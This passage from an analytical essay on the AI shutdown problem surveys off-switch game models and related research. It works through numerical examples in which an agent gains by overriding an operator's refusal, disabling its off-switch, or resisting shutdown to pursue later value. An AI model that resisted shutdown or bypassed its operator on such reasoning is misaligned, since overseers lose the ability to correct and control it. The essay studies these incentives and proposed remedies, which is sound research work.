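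Benavoli and colleagues object that it is unrealistic for Wängberg and colleagues to represent an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. I think this objection has little force for one decision with two options, because whoever fails to choose the better option has chosen the worse one, whatever the reason. It would matter more if the operator had more options, because a person who misses the best one rarely picks the very worst. Benavoli and colleagues also complain that the agent in this model never learns anything about the operator's preferences, which is a fair description of the model's limits.

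### When the agent hears "no" and books anyway

In the model with β, the operator hardly ever makes a mistake when the stakes are high. Neth considers mistakes that are equally likely whatever the stakes. Rob, the assistant from the hotel example, holds the more confident of its two beliefs, that the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Alice now gives the wrong answer with probability ε, saying no to a hotel she wants or yes to one she doesn't.

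As before, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. A good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one costs 5, so deferring is now worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is still worth 40. If ε is greater than 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

Suppose ε is 2% and Rob hears a no. The chance of hearing one is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 11.6%, so Rob should now be 84% sure that Alice doesn't want the hotel. But a bad booking would lose only 5 on average, while a good one would gain 45, so Rob's estimate of the booking's value falls from 40 to about 2.8. Rob has learned a lot from Alice's refusal and thinks she probably means it, but would still book the room if the choice were its own.

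For a belief spread evenly from −a to b, where b is larger than a, the error rate at which Rob stops asking is a²/(a² + b²). For the less confident belief, from −40 to 60, that rate is about 31%. If Rob thought the booking was worth between −1 and 99, one misleading answer in 9,000 would be enough for Rob to stop asking. Neth points out more generally that, for any error rate above zero, some belief is confident enough to make Rob go ahead without asking.

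The 1.2% figure, or about one error in 80, doesn't apply to agents in general. It is so low because Rob gains little from asking, only 0.5 even if Alice never errs, so almost any drawback outweighs the benefit. The case is still worrying because Rob's confidence may be unwarranted, and because the same calculation applies to bigger decisions. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough in the plan and doubts that people's answers reflect what they want, it carries out the plan without asking.

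Better communication would remove some of the errors, such as Rob mishearing Alice over a bad connection. Neth argues that others are harder to remove, because people lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves and sometimes for strategic reasons. Building an agent that takes every answer at face value wouldn't help much, because it would be bad at any task that depends on understanding people, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

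One reply is that Rob is right to book if Alice's answers are unreliable. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial belief is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to help designers who can't write down the correct utility function, and they may find it just as hard to write down a reasonable initial belief. (An agent whose beliefs exclude the truth altogether raises further problems, which come later.)

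### An agent that knows something its operator doesn't

So far the operator has known U, even if she sometimes acted on it badly. Garber and colleagues remove that assumption. In their version of the game, the agent and the operator each see part of the situation, and the agent can still have a reason to bypass her even though she makes the best decision she can with what she knows.

In their main example, the operator wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs for running the code are:

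| Operator's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system fails harmlessly. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the agent always defers. An operator with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she presses the switch. An operator with version 2.0 faces an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets the code run. The expected payoff is half of 2, which is 1.

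Now suppose the agent runs legacy code at once and defers only when it has modern code. The operator makes the same decisions as before. The four combinations are worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the highest average the two can achieve, so the agent sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational operator for her own benefit.

The reason is that she always makes the wrong decision when the code is legacy code. She stops it on version 1.0, where running it would be worth 3, and allows it on version 2.0, where running it is worth -1. Before she decides, an agent that knows it has legacy code estimates that running it is worth 1. If she pressed the switch, the agent would learn that she has version 1.0 and should raise its estimate to 3, so the press would be evidence in favor of running the code.

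The agent could avoid this by telling the operator what it knows. If she learned the agent's code before deciding, she would allow only the two good combinations, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, there is always a best strategy in which it defers every time. But if the operator can communicate everything she has observed, there is also a best strategy in which the agent never defers.

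Both results follow from a more general one about redundant observations, which are observations that add nothing about the situation to what the other player has observed. The agent can always defer without loss if its own observations are redundant, as they are in the original off-switch game, where the operator knows U. If the operator's observations are redundant, the agent never needs to defer. It already has all the relevant information she would use to decide, so her press would give it no new information and it can make the best decision itself.

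This holds even if neither player knows everything. An agent may be very unsure whether the code will work, but that gives it a reason to defer only if the operator has relevant information that it lacks. Under the theorem, the agent never needs to defer, but deferring could be equally good. If asking has any drawback, such as a short delay, deferring is worse.

### Why telling the operator more can backfire

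It would be natural to conclude that an operator can make the agent defer more by informing herself better. Garber and colleagues show that this isn't always so. In a variant of the file example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B:

| Operator's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
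| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the operator can see only the first digit of her version number. She can't tell 1.0 from 1.1, and running the code on those two versions is harmful on average, so she allows it only on version 2.0. The agent's best policy is always to defer, and the expected payoff is 1.

Then she learns to read the whole version number. She can now allow code B on version 1.1 and still stop it on version 1.0, where it does the most damage. But she doesn't know which code the agent has, so she would also stop code A on version 1.0, where its payoff is 1, and allow it on version 1.1, where its payoff is -2. The agent now does best to defer when it has code B and to run code A without deferring. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the agent always deferred.

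With the additional information, the code can run in every case except the one that loses 5, but only if the agent doesn't defer to the operator on code A. In other examples, new information makes the agent defer more, and Garber and colleagues found no simple rule that covers them all. The agent can also defer less when it is given less information, or when it can send the operator a few more messages but still can't send her everything it knows.

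In these examples, bypassing the operator raises the payoff that she and the agent share. Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing her could still be harmful, because a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, and an agent that maximises it could avoid shutdown at the expense of the rest. I think this is a good reason for caution, though the examples contain no such harm. They show that a rational operator and a shared goal don't guarantee that an agent leaves its off-switch working.

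An agent's private knowledge can also stop it from asking when asking would have helped. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall, so going ahead is worth −840 on average. The floor operator can't read the sensors. She thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard and values the job at 430 if there is none, so she expects it to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

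The robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking lowers the payoff by 100. It expects the operator to trust it whether it asks or not, because she would intervene only if she put the chance of a hazard above 34%. Since asking wouldn't change her decision, the robot goes ahead and the stack falls.

The operator can't detect the hazard, so her decision doesn't depend on it. If she and the robot both understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard, the question itself would be her evidence, and her decision would depend on the hazard. Tong calculates that this understanding would be worth an average of 96 more per decision than always going ahead, even after accounting for the cost of asking and the robot's doubts about what the operator values.

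## How expecting to do better later becomes a reason to resist shutdown

In the off-switch game, an agent that shuts down gives up one action. The assistant that orders a firm's stock would also give up every later order, so it may agree with its operator that today's order is bad and still calculate that it should stay on.

### Adding a second period

Let U1 be the value of the agent's present action, and let U2 be its later value, meaning the value of everything it expects to achieve afterwards if it stays on. Shutdown is still worth 0. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, sets how much later value counts today. Later value counts in full when d = 1 and at half when d = 0.5.

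Suppose the operator presses the switch and the agent can ignore her. If it must either carry on with the present action or shut down, it gains by carrying on when

E[U1 | press] + d × E[U2 | press] > 0

In the opening example, the assistant expects to lose 10 today and make 50 later. With no discounting, the sum is 40.

Often the agent can also pause, which means dropping the present action while staying switched on. If resisting the shutdown costs it c, it gains by staying on when

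d × E[U2 | press] > c

The assistant would cancel today's orders and make 50 − c instead of 40. Pausing can give the assistant a stronger reason to stay on, since the action the operator objected to no longer counts against staying on. This can happen even though pausing looks like a concession to her.

In both conditions, the agent has already taken the press into account, and it stays on because the press hasn't lowered its estimate of U2 enough.

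For an agent with a fixed reward, the operator's wishes don't change that estimate. Russell's coffee robot might learn from a press that its owner no longer wants coffee, but it gets the same reward for tomorrow's cup whether or not she wants it, so E[U2 | press] equals E[U2]. The robot could still learn a useful fact from a press, such as that the café has closed, but it can't learn that fetching coffee is the wrong goal.

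An agent that serves the operator's interests can learn more when she presses the off-switch, but how much it learns about U2 depends on why she pressed it. A short-sighted operator considers only U1, the value of the present action. If U1 and U2 are independent, the agent learns nothing about U2 from her press, and it has the same reason to stay on as the coffee robot.

### An illustration

As an illustration, suppose U1 is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and U2 is independent of it with a mean of 8. The agent doesn't discount the future. The operator judges the present action perfectly and presses the off-switch whenever U1 is below 0, without considering U2.

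If the human presses the off-switch, the agent learns that U1 is between −10 and 0, so −5 on average. Carrying on is then worth −5 + 8 = 3, which is better than shutting down.

The agent can work this out before the operator decides anything. The table shows what it expects from three policies if resisting costs nothing.

| Policy | If she presses | If she doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch working and obey | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
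| Disable the switch and act | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| Listen, but pause instead of shutting down | 8 | 13 | 10.5 |

Disabling the switch leaves the agent 1.5 units better off on average than leaving it working, because there is a 50% chance of a press and a press would destroy 3 units. The agent does even better if it hears the operator's verdict and makes the final decision itself.

The operator judges every present action correctly, but the switch also stops the later work, and many of her presses are mistakes given the total value of the present action and the later work. If U2 were always exactly 8, the total would be negative only when U1 was below −8, which happens 10% of the time, but she presses 50% of the time. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to her because it covers an operator who correctly judges the total value of everything the switch will stop.

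Nor is the agent working against her. If its figures are right, she is better off by 1.5 on average with a disabled switch.

The assumption that U1 and U2 are independent matters a great deal, because a bad order today is often a sign of more bad orders to come. Suppose the agent expects U2 to be 1 unit lower for every unit by which U1 falls below zero. A press of the off-switch then lowers its estimate of U2 from 8 to 3. Carrying on is worth −5 + 3 = −2, so an agent that can't pause shuts down. An agent that can pause still gains 3 by staying on. The press would have to lower its estimate of U2 by the full 8 to remove this reason to stay on.

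The assistant in the opening example does not lower its estimate at all. It believes it has found the mistake that caused today's losses, so it doesn't use them to predict how it will do tomorrow.

### A hundred rounds

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds. In each round the agent can act, do nothing, shut down or propose an action to the operator. The operator can reply to a proposal only by approving it or telling the agent to shut down, and the agent then chooses whether to obey. Both want the highest total reward over all the rounds, counting later rounds as much as earlier ones.

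Suppose the agent has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the operator tells it to shut down. The agent correctly infers that the first action is harmful. If the game had only one round, it would shut down. With 99 rounds left, it does nothing for the rest of this round and proposes the second action in the next. As long as it has other actions to propose, it won't obey the shutdown instruction.

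Even a pessimistic agent can reach this conclusion. Suppose it assigns the second action only a 1% chance of being good, and a good action is worth 1 per round. If the operator approves the action in round two, the agent can repeat it for 99 rounds, and if she refuses, the agent loses nothing. Asking her is therefore worth 0.01 × 99, or about 1, on average.

In the one-round game, an agent accepts its off-switch because it values the operator's judgement. Over many rounds, her judgement also makes staying on look safe, because the agent can check each new idea with her before trying it. Its later value can't fall below zero if she is a reliable judge and asking her doesn't reduce that value.

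The difficulty arises partly because the operator can reject a proposal only by ordering a shutdown. A third reply, "wait", would let her reject it without shutting the AI down.

Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that when their agents disobey the order to shut down, they typically pause and look for more information. Such an agent is unlikely to carry out the action the operator rejected, so it avoids the immediate harm. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. In their game, though, an agent can stay on by doing nothing. Disobedience would be more worrying if the agent had to disable a switch or copy itself to another server to stay on.

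Extra rounds also make the operator's job harder, because a plan with many steps and branches is harder to evaluate than a single action. Freedman and Gleave expect her to make more mistakes as plans get longer, which gives the agent more reason to disregard her. She could approve plans that require the agent to check with her before every small action, but then the number of questions grows with the number of rounds. A household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug would be too annoying to use. A reader replying to the post doubted that small actions are always easy to judge. An AI might send harmful instructions over the internet, and a person who approved each bit separately would have no idea what the instructions did.

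### Staying on in order to learn

An agent may also value its future because it expects to learn what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote "Corrigibility", makes this argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations.

He imagines an agent that considers three goals, A, B and C, equally likely to be the right one. No single outcome is nearly ideal for all three. The agent believes that people know which goal is right, at least in the sense that they tend to pursue it. It begins to work mostly on A and sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that A is wrong, which leaves B and C equally likely.

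Yudkowsky initially gives the agent five policies. The figures in the table are an added illustration, based on the assumptions that the agent achieves 100 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, that a compromise between B and C achieves 55 either way, and that people left to themselves achieve 60.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Continue with A | 0 |
| Switch to B | 50 |
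| Switch to C | 50 |
| Compromise between B and C | 55 |
| Shut down and leave the work to people | 60 |

The agent chooses to shut down because people know which goal to pursue, even though it is much better than they are at pursuing one. It may not shut down if the goals are easy to combine. If goal B is to make paperclips and goal C is to make staples, filling half the universe with each would probably beat anything people would do.

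Yudkowsky then adds a sixth policy, in which the agent avoids shutdown, gathers evidence about which goal is right, and pursues that goal. If the agent expects to identify the right goal 90% of the time, this policy is worth 90. It is worth more than shutting down whenever the agent expects to be right more than 60% of the time, and guessing would already make it right half the time. The agent resists shutdown now because it expects to be well informed later, even though it accepts that people currently know better.

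A designer might try to block the sixth policy by making the agent believe it can't learn the right goal from observation. Yudkowsky argues that this would also remove the agent's reason to shut down. The agent shuts down and leaves the work to people because it believes that what they do depends on which goal is right. If so, it can learn the right goal by watching them.

Good's theorem helps explain why the sixth policy is attractive. If learning is free and leaves the agent's options open, the agent will always expect to decide at least as well later as it would now. It may be wrong about how much it will learn, but the expectation doesn't require vanity or any special drive to survive.

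The agent may also be able to learn an action's value without the operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave this as a reason why an agent might disable its switch, but left games with several periods to future work. Suppose the value of a single action is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. If a perfect operator decides whether to allow the action, it is worth 2.5 on average. The agent also gets 2.5 on average if it disables the switch, finds out the value for itself and then decides, so it has no reason to prefer either option.

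If the operator makes the wrong decision one time in ten, deferring is worth only 2. An agent that can learn the answer by tomorrow gets 2.5 × d by waiting, so it prefers to disable the switch if d is above 0.8.

Yudkowsky's example also shows that treating shutdown as worth 0 can exaggerate what the agent loses, because people carry on with the work after the agent has gone. If the stock-ordering firm shut its assistant down to check it overnight and restarted it in the morning, the assistant would lose very little of the 50 it expects to make. The agent has most reason to resist when it thinks that the shutdown is permanent and that nobody else would do the work as well as it would.

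### What a patient agent will pay

Resisting shutdown usually takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could spend on its work. Thornley proves a theorem that gives reason to doubt that this loss would stop the agent from resisting.

The pair (x, y) stands for a history in which the agent achieves x now and y later, and (x, shutdown) stands for one in which it achieves x now and then shuts down because somebody presses the button. Thornley calls an agent minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would give up some amount e now for a large enough gain later, and would refuse an extra e now if it meant a large enough loss later. In symbols, it prefers (i − e, j + ke) to (i, j), and (i, j) to (i + e, j − le), where k and l set how large the later gain and loss have to be.

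If the agent likes (i, j) at least as much as (i, shutdown), it must prefer (i − e, j + ke) to (i, shutdown), so it is willing to lose e now to stay on and collect the later gain. If it likes (i, shutdown) at least as much as (i, j), it must prefer (i, shutdown) to (i + e, j − le), so it would give up e now to get itself shut down. An agent that can compare every pair of histories falls into at least one of these cases.

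The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two histories if they have the same value at each step and the button press, if any, comes at the same time.

The theorem alone doesn't determine whether the agent will give something up to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed. An agent that expects to do well later will give something up to prevent it.

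Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. We might reasonably want this agent to prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down tomorrow and spending one more step discovering nothing before it shuts down. It will then give up the 50 facts today if that lets it prevent the shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow.

The two-period condition gives the same result in a simpler form. An agent will give up at most d × E[U2 | press] to stay on. In the earlier illustration that is 8d, so a perfectly patient agent (d = 1) would give up at most 8, and an agent with d = 0.5 at most 4.

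Designers could therefore make agents less patient, for instance by training them with rewards that shrink over time. In the illustration, an agent that can't pause obeys the press if −5 + 8d is below zero, so d must be below 0.625. If the agent expects to make 8 every day from tomorrow onwards, d must be below about 0.38 for it to obey. An agent that impatient wouldn't give up 1 unit today to gain 2.5 tomorrow, so it would be a poor choice for ordering stock. Even then, an agent that can pause will stay on if it loses little enough by resisting.

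Thornley calls impatience a promising option but points out that a drawback always remains. A more patient agent is more useful, but it will also give up more to control its shutdown button. The approach works only if people can ensure that tampering with the button would require the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

Training the agent to dislike tampering gives it more reason not to tamper, but a patient agent would give up a good deal to find a method that the training didn't cover. It may also meet an opportunity so much better than anything in training that its dislike of tampering doesn't stop it.

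Other researchers have linked patience to shutdown by counting possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) considers agents that care only about their long-run average reward, so they don't discount later rewards. Suppose such an agent can end up in any of three states, one of which is shutdown, and stays there for good. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, shutdown is the best choice only one time in three. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains the pattern by noting that an agent loses its other options when it enters a state that leads only to itself. It also criticises this literature for moving from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources at other agents' expense, a step for which it finds no extended argument.

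*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a related proof by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that an agent never met in training. Some reward functions make shutdown the best choice. If the reward for shutdown in any of these functions is swapped with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to, a patient enough agent will no longer choose shutdown. If the agent was equally likely to learn either the original function or the swapped one, it has at most an even chance of favouring shutdown, and the chance shrinks as the number of such states grows.

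Thorstad rejects the assumption that the two are equally likely. AI systems learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino snake either, even if it had never encountered one. Likewise, a model that learned in training to honour shutdown requests may also honour them in new situations.

This is a good objection to counting goals, but it doesn't affect the two-period condition. That condition applies to any agent that maximises expected value and expects enough value from its future, however common or rare its goals are.

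### Whether the agent should trust its forecast

The argument now depends on E[U2 | press], and Thorstad argues that a request to shut down should lower it. He says Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it once he asks. In the same way, an agent that would like to stay on may prefer to shut down when asked, because the request is a credible warning that something terrible could happen.

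A warning of this kind wouldn't have to be very strong. Suppose that in the earlier illustration the agent concludes from the press that staying on carries a 1% risk of a disaster worth −1,000. Its estimate of U2 falls from 8 to about −2, and it shuts down even if it can pause. In the original illustration, the agent also updated correctly on the press, but it stayed on because the press was evidence only about the present action. Thorstad's argument succeeds if the agent has reason to think the operator was also warning it about its future.

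The agent also needs a sound forecast. Suppose the stock-ordering assistant will make 50 if it has found its mistake and lose 50 if it hasn't. It is 99% sure it has, so it values staying on at 49. But if its true chance of being right is 22%, staying on is worth −28, and it should let the operator switch it off.

Real AI systems have made errors of this size. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks and had a separate copy of each model estimate the chance of success. Before any work began, the estimates for Gemini 3 Pro averaged 99%, but it succeeded 22% of the time. After seeing the finished work, copies of GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success, but the actual rate was 35%. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61%, and the actual rate was 27%.

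More recent tests have also found overconfidence, though less of it. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a task and estimated their chance of solving it. The least overconfident, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

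These forecasts concern single pieces of work or tasks that the models had not yet attempted, whereas the assistant has just failed and expects to do better. An experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) comes closer to this. Each model was offered nine programming contracts in a row and could see how its earlier ones had turned out. It could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. It had an even chance of being able to do each task, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average.

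Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and continued to earn almost nothing. After eight contracts, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices made sense given their forecasts, and found that they roughly did. The models made poor decisions because their forecasts were inflated. Similarly, an agent that resists shutdown could correctly weigh its present losses against the value it expects to provide later, and still be wrong to stay on because it overestimated that value.

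It is less clear whether agents correct their forecasts during a task. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), agents generally expected near-complete success at the start and lowered their forecasts towards the true result as they worked. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through longer software tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell during a task, but by about the same amount whether the work was going to succeed or fail. This drop makes an agent less overconfident on average but doesn't help it tell a good plan from a bad one.

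An expectation of improvement can still be well founded. The assistant could reread the two suppliers' catalogues and compare its results with the correct prices, check how its past forecasts turned out, or look for reasons its fix might fail. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs instead of checking whether the work was correct, the share of failed tasks that the models confidently expected to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. Without some such test, the 50 units are only the assistant's opinion of an untried fix.

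The agent in the 100-round game has a better case for staying on than the agent in Yudkowsky's example. It expects to improve by asking the operator about each new action, so its forecast is sound if she judges well and it does as she says. Yudkowsky's agent relies on its own ability to work out what people want, which is harder to check in advance.

An agent may not know its own prospects better than others do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked language models to predict how they would behave in various situations. When the models saw records of their own past behaviour, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Another model that read the same records reached 0.28. Both figures are low, and they concern behaviour in general rather than success at a job, but they suggest that the useful information was in the records, which an operator can read too.

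## What changes when the operator knows what the agent expects

An operator can read an agent's forecast as well as its records. Suppose the stock-ordering assistant tells its operator that it has found its mistake and expects to make 50 units from tomorrow on. She replies that she has taken this forecast into account and still wants it to shut down. The assistant can no longer assume she was thinking only of today's orders.

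The operator's reply should change the assistant's plans if she considers the later value when deciding whether to press the off-switch, she has information about that value that the assistant lacks, and the assistant knows both of these things.

### Counting the future without knowing more about it

In the earlier two-period illustration, the value of the present action, U1, is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and the agent expects its later value, U2, to be 8. Suppose the operator accepts this estimate and presses the off-switch only when U1 + 8 is below 0. She presses it 10% of the time, when U1 is between −10 and −8, and U1 averages −9 in those cases. Continuing after a press is therefore worth −9 + 8 = −1 on average, so an agent that must either continue or shut down will shut down.

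The agent also has a reason to leave the switch working beforehand. In the 90% of cases where the operator doesn't press it, U1 averages 1 and the total averages 9, so leaving the switch working is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, compared with 8 for disabling it. With the short-sighted operator, leaving it working was worth 6.5 and disabling it was worth 8.

The advantage is small, and it disappears if the agent can pause. After the operator presses the switch, the agent can drop its present action but still act later, which is worth 8, instead of shutting down, which is worth 0. If resisting carries no penalty, letting her decide and pausing only if she presses is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.9 on average. Her decision takes the future into account, but she uses the agent's own estimate of its value, so the agent learns nothing about U2 from her press.

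Better information doesn't make an operator more helpful to the agent if she ignores it when deciding whether to press the off-switch. She may know that a supplier is about to close, but if she presses the switch only because today's order is bad, the agent can't infer anything about the supplier.

In the remaining case, she is far-sighted but the agent thinks she is short-sighted. As before, it will assign a value of 3 to continuing after she presses the switch, so it will ignore her, even though continuing is worth −1. Because it expects only 6.5 if the switch works, it may disable the switch before she decides anything.

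The agent avoids this mistake and shuts down only if it was at least 94% sure before the press that the operator was far-sighted. A short-sighted operator presses five times as often in this example, so a press is evidence that she is short-sighted. If the agent began by thinking the two kinds of operator equally likely, then after a press it should put the chance that she is far-sighted at only one in six, and it would value continuing at about 2.3.

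How often the operator has pressed the switch could help settle the question, since an operator who presses half the time is probably not taking into account a future worth 8. The opposite mistake is to take a short-sighted operator for a far-sighted one. The agent then obeys when it would do better to continue, which loses 1.5 on average compared with disabling the switch but leaves the operator in control.

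### A separate command to wait

Freedman and Gleave repair their 100-round game by adding the third reply mentioned earlier, "wait", which tells the agent to drop its proposal but stay on. This reply changes what a shutdown order means.

Suppose the agent can take action A, worth −1 each time, or action B, worth 1. It proposes A first. The operator should say "wait", because the agent can then propose B in the next round. If she orders a shutdown instead, the agent can conclude that B isn't worth taking either, so it has no incentive to stay on.

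The extra command also helps the agent tell what kind of operator it has. A short-sighted operator who objects only to the present action can say "wait", so the agent no longer has to guess whether a shutdown order was an objection to that action alone.

In the illustration where U2 is known to be 8, an operator with all three commands would never order a shutdown. She would approve actions worth more than 0 and answer "wait" to the rest, for an average of 10.5. The pausing agent achieved the same average by disobeying the short-sighted operator. Its disobedience did no harm in this case because nobody had a reason to want it off.

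The repair requires a lot from the operator. Freedman and Gleave's agent has two actions, and she knows what both are worth. A capable agent might think of a third she has never considered. It could then infer from her shutdown order only that the actions she knows about aren't worth taking, and it could again gain by staying on to propose the new one. She also has to choose carefully between the two commands. If she orders a shutdown whenever she is in a hurry, the agent will learn to read the order as "wait".

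A designer could let the operator send more than a shutdown command. Benavoli and colleagues model the shutdown problem with a message that contains both the command and the human's preferences between possible acts, so the agent can learn those preferences when she tells it to stop.

### An operator who can see the future better

The case for obeying is much stronger if the operator knows something about the agent's later value. Suppose U2 is 12 with probability 0.9 and −28 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 28 = 8, as before. For example, the assistant's repair might work well on most days but might also have a fault that will eventually empty the firm's account.

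The agent can't tell which future it faces. The operator can, except that she gets it wrong with probability e in either direction, and she presses when she sees the bad one. To give the agent its strongest reason to stay on, assume it can pause for free, so that only U2 matters. If it obeys her, it expects

0.9 × (1 − e) × 12 − 0.1 × e × 28 = 10.8 − 13.6e

If it stays on whatever she does, it expects 8. Obeying is better when e is below 2.8/13.6, or about 21%.

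| Error rate e | Chance of a press | Share of presses that are mistakes | Estimate of U2 after a press | Value of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | −28 | 10.8 |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | −8 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 26% | 69% | −0.3 | 8.1 |
| 25% | 30% | 75% | 2 | 7.4 |

When the operator's error rate is 10%, half of her presses are mistakes, because good futures are much more common than bad ones. The agent should still obey, because the bad future would lose more than twice what the good one would gain, which makes shutting down better whenever the chance of the bad future is above 30%. An agent could therefore be right that the operator is usually wrong when she presses, and still have no good reason to stay on.

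Wrongly stopping good futures weakens the case for obeying the operator more than missing bad ones does. If she never misses a bad future, the agent should obey her as long as she stops fewer than 26% of the good ones. If she misses half of the bad ones, that limit falls to 13%.

If the agent wrongly assumes the operator is short-sighted, it uses none of this information. When e is 10%, her pressing the off-switch should lower the agent's estimate of U2 from 8 to −8. Instead, the agent keeps its estimate at 8 and stays on, which is worse than obeying by 1.4 on average.

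A "wait" command would still be useful here. Suppose the present action is again worth between −10 and 10, independently of the future, and the operator makes no mistakes. If she can only approve or shut down, she approves even harmful actions when the future is good, because a future worth 12 outweighs the worst of them. The average result is 10.8. If she can also say "wait", she blocks the harmful actions and keeps the good future, and the average rises to 13.05.

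### Why a deliberate press points to other information

The agent may not know whether its operator has any special information. But if she presses the switch knowing what the agent expects, the agent can sometimes infer that she must have some.

Suppose the operator and the agent have the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities given the same evidence. The agent tells her that it expects staying on to be worth 8 more than shutting down. If this forecast were her only evidence, she should expect 8 too, because the true value averages 8 across the cases where a sound forecaster predicts 8. She would then leave the agent on. If she weighs future value correctly and still presses the off-switch, she must have other evidence.

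A result in game theory makes the argument more general. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. For example, if two people watch something happen and see each other watching, it becomes common knowledge between them.

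Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, and the one who sees tails puts it at one third. Once they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both change their estimate to one half.

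*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) explains how the proof covers expected values as well as probabilities. The same steps rule out a standing disagreement about shutdown. Let V be the value of staying on minus the value of shutting down, and suppose it is common knowledge that the agent expects V to be positive and the operator expects it to be negative. The operator's private information sorts the situations that fit their common knowledge into groups. V has a negative average in each group, so its average over all these situations is negative. The agent's private information sorts the same situations into different groups, each with a positive average, so the overall average is positive. With a common prior, the two overall averages must be equal, which is a contradiction.

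Aaronson similarly argues that an offer to sell you a share for $50 is itself a reason to think the share is worth less. An operator who gives up an assistant that promises her firm 50 units is in a similar position to the seller, so the assistant should consider what she might know that it doesn't. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

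### Knowing each other's opinion is not enough

The theorem fails if the operator and the agent merely know each other's forecasts. Aumann shows this with an example of four equally likely possibilities, which also applies to the assistant. Suppose one of four faults caused the assistant's losses, and its repair fixes only faults 1 and 4. Staying on is worth 10 if the repair works and −8 if it doesn't.

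The assistant can tell from its logs whether the fault is in the first pair (1 or 2) or the second (3 or 4). The operator can tell from her own check only whether it is fault 4. The actual fault is 1. The assistant gives its repair an even chance of working and values staying on at 1. The operator has ruled out only fault 4, so she gives the repair one chance in three and values staying on at −2.

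Each can work out the other's figure. The assistant knows the fault is 1 or 2, so it knows that the operator has ruled out fault 4. She knows that the assistant is at even odds, because its repair cures exactly one fault in each pair. Both know that they disagree, but the disagreement isn't common knowledge. As far as she can tell, the fault might be 3, and then the assistant couldn't rule out fault 4, in which case she would know the repair works.

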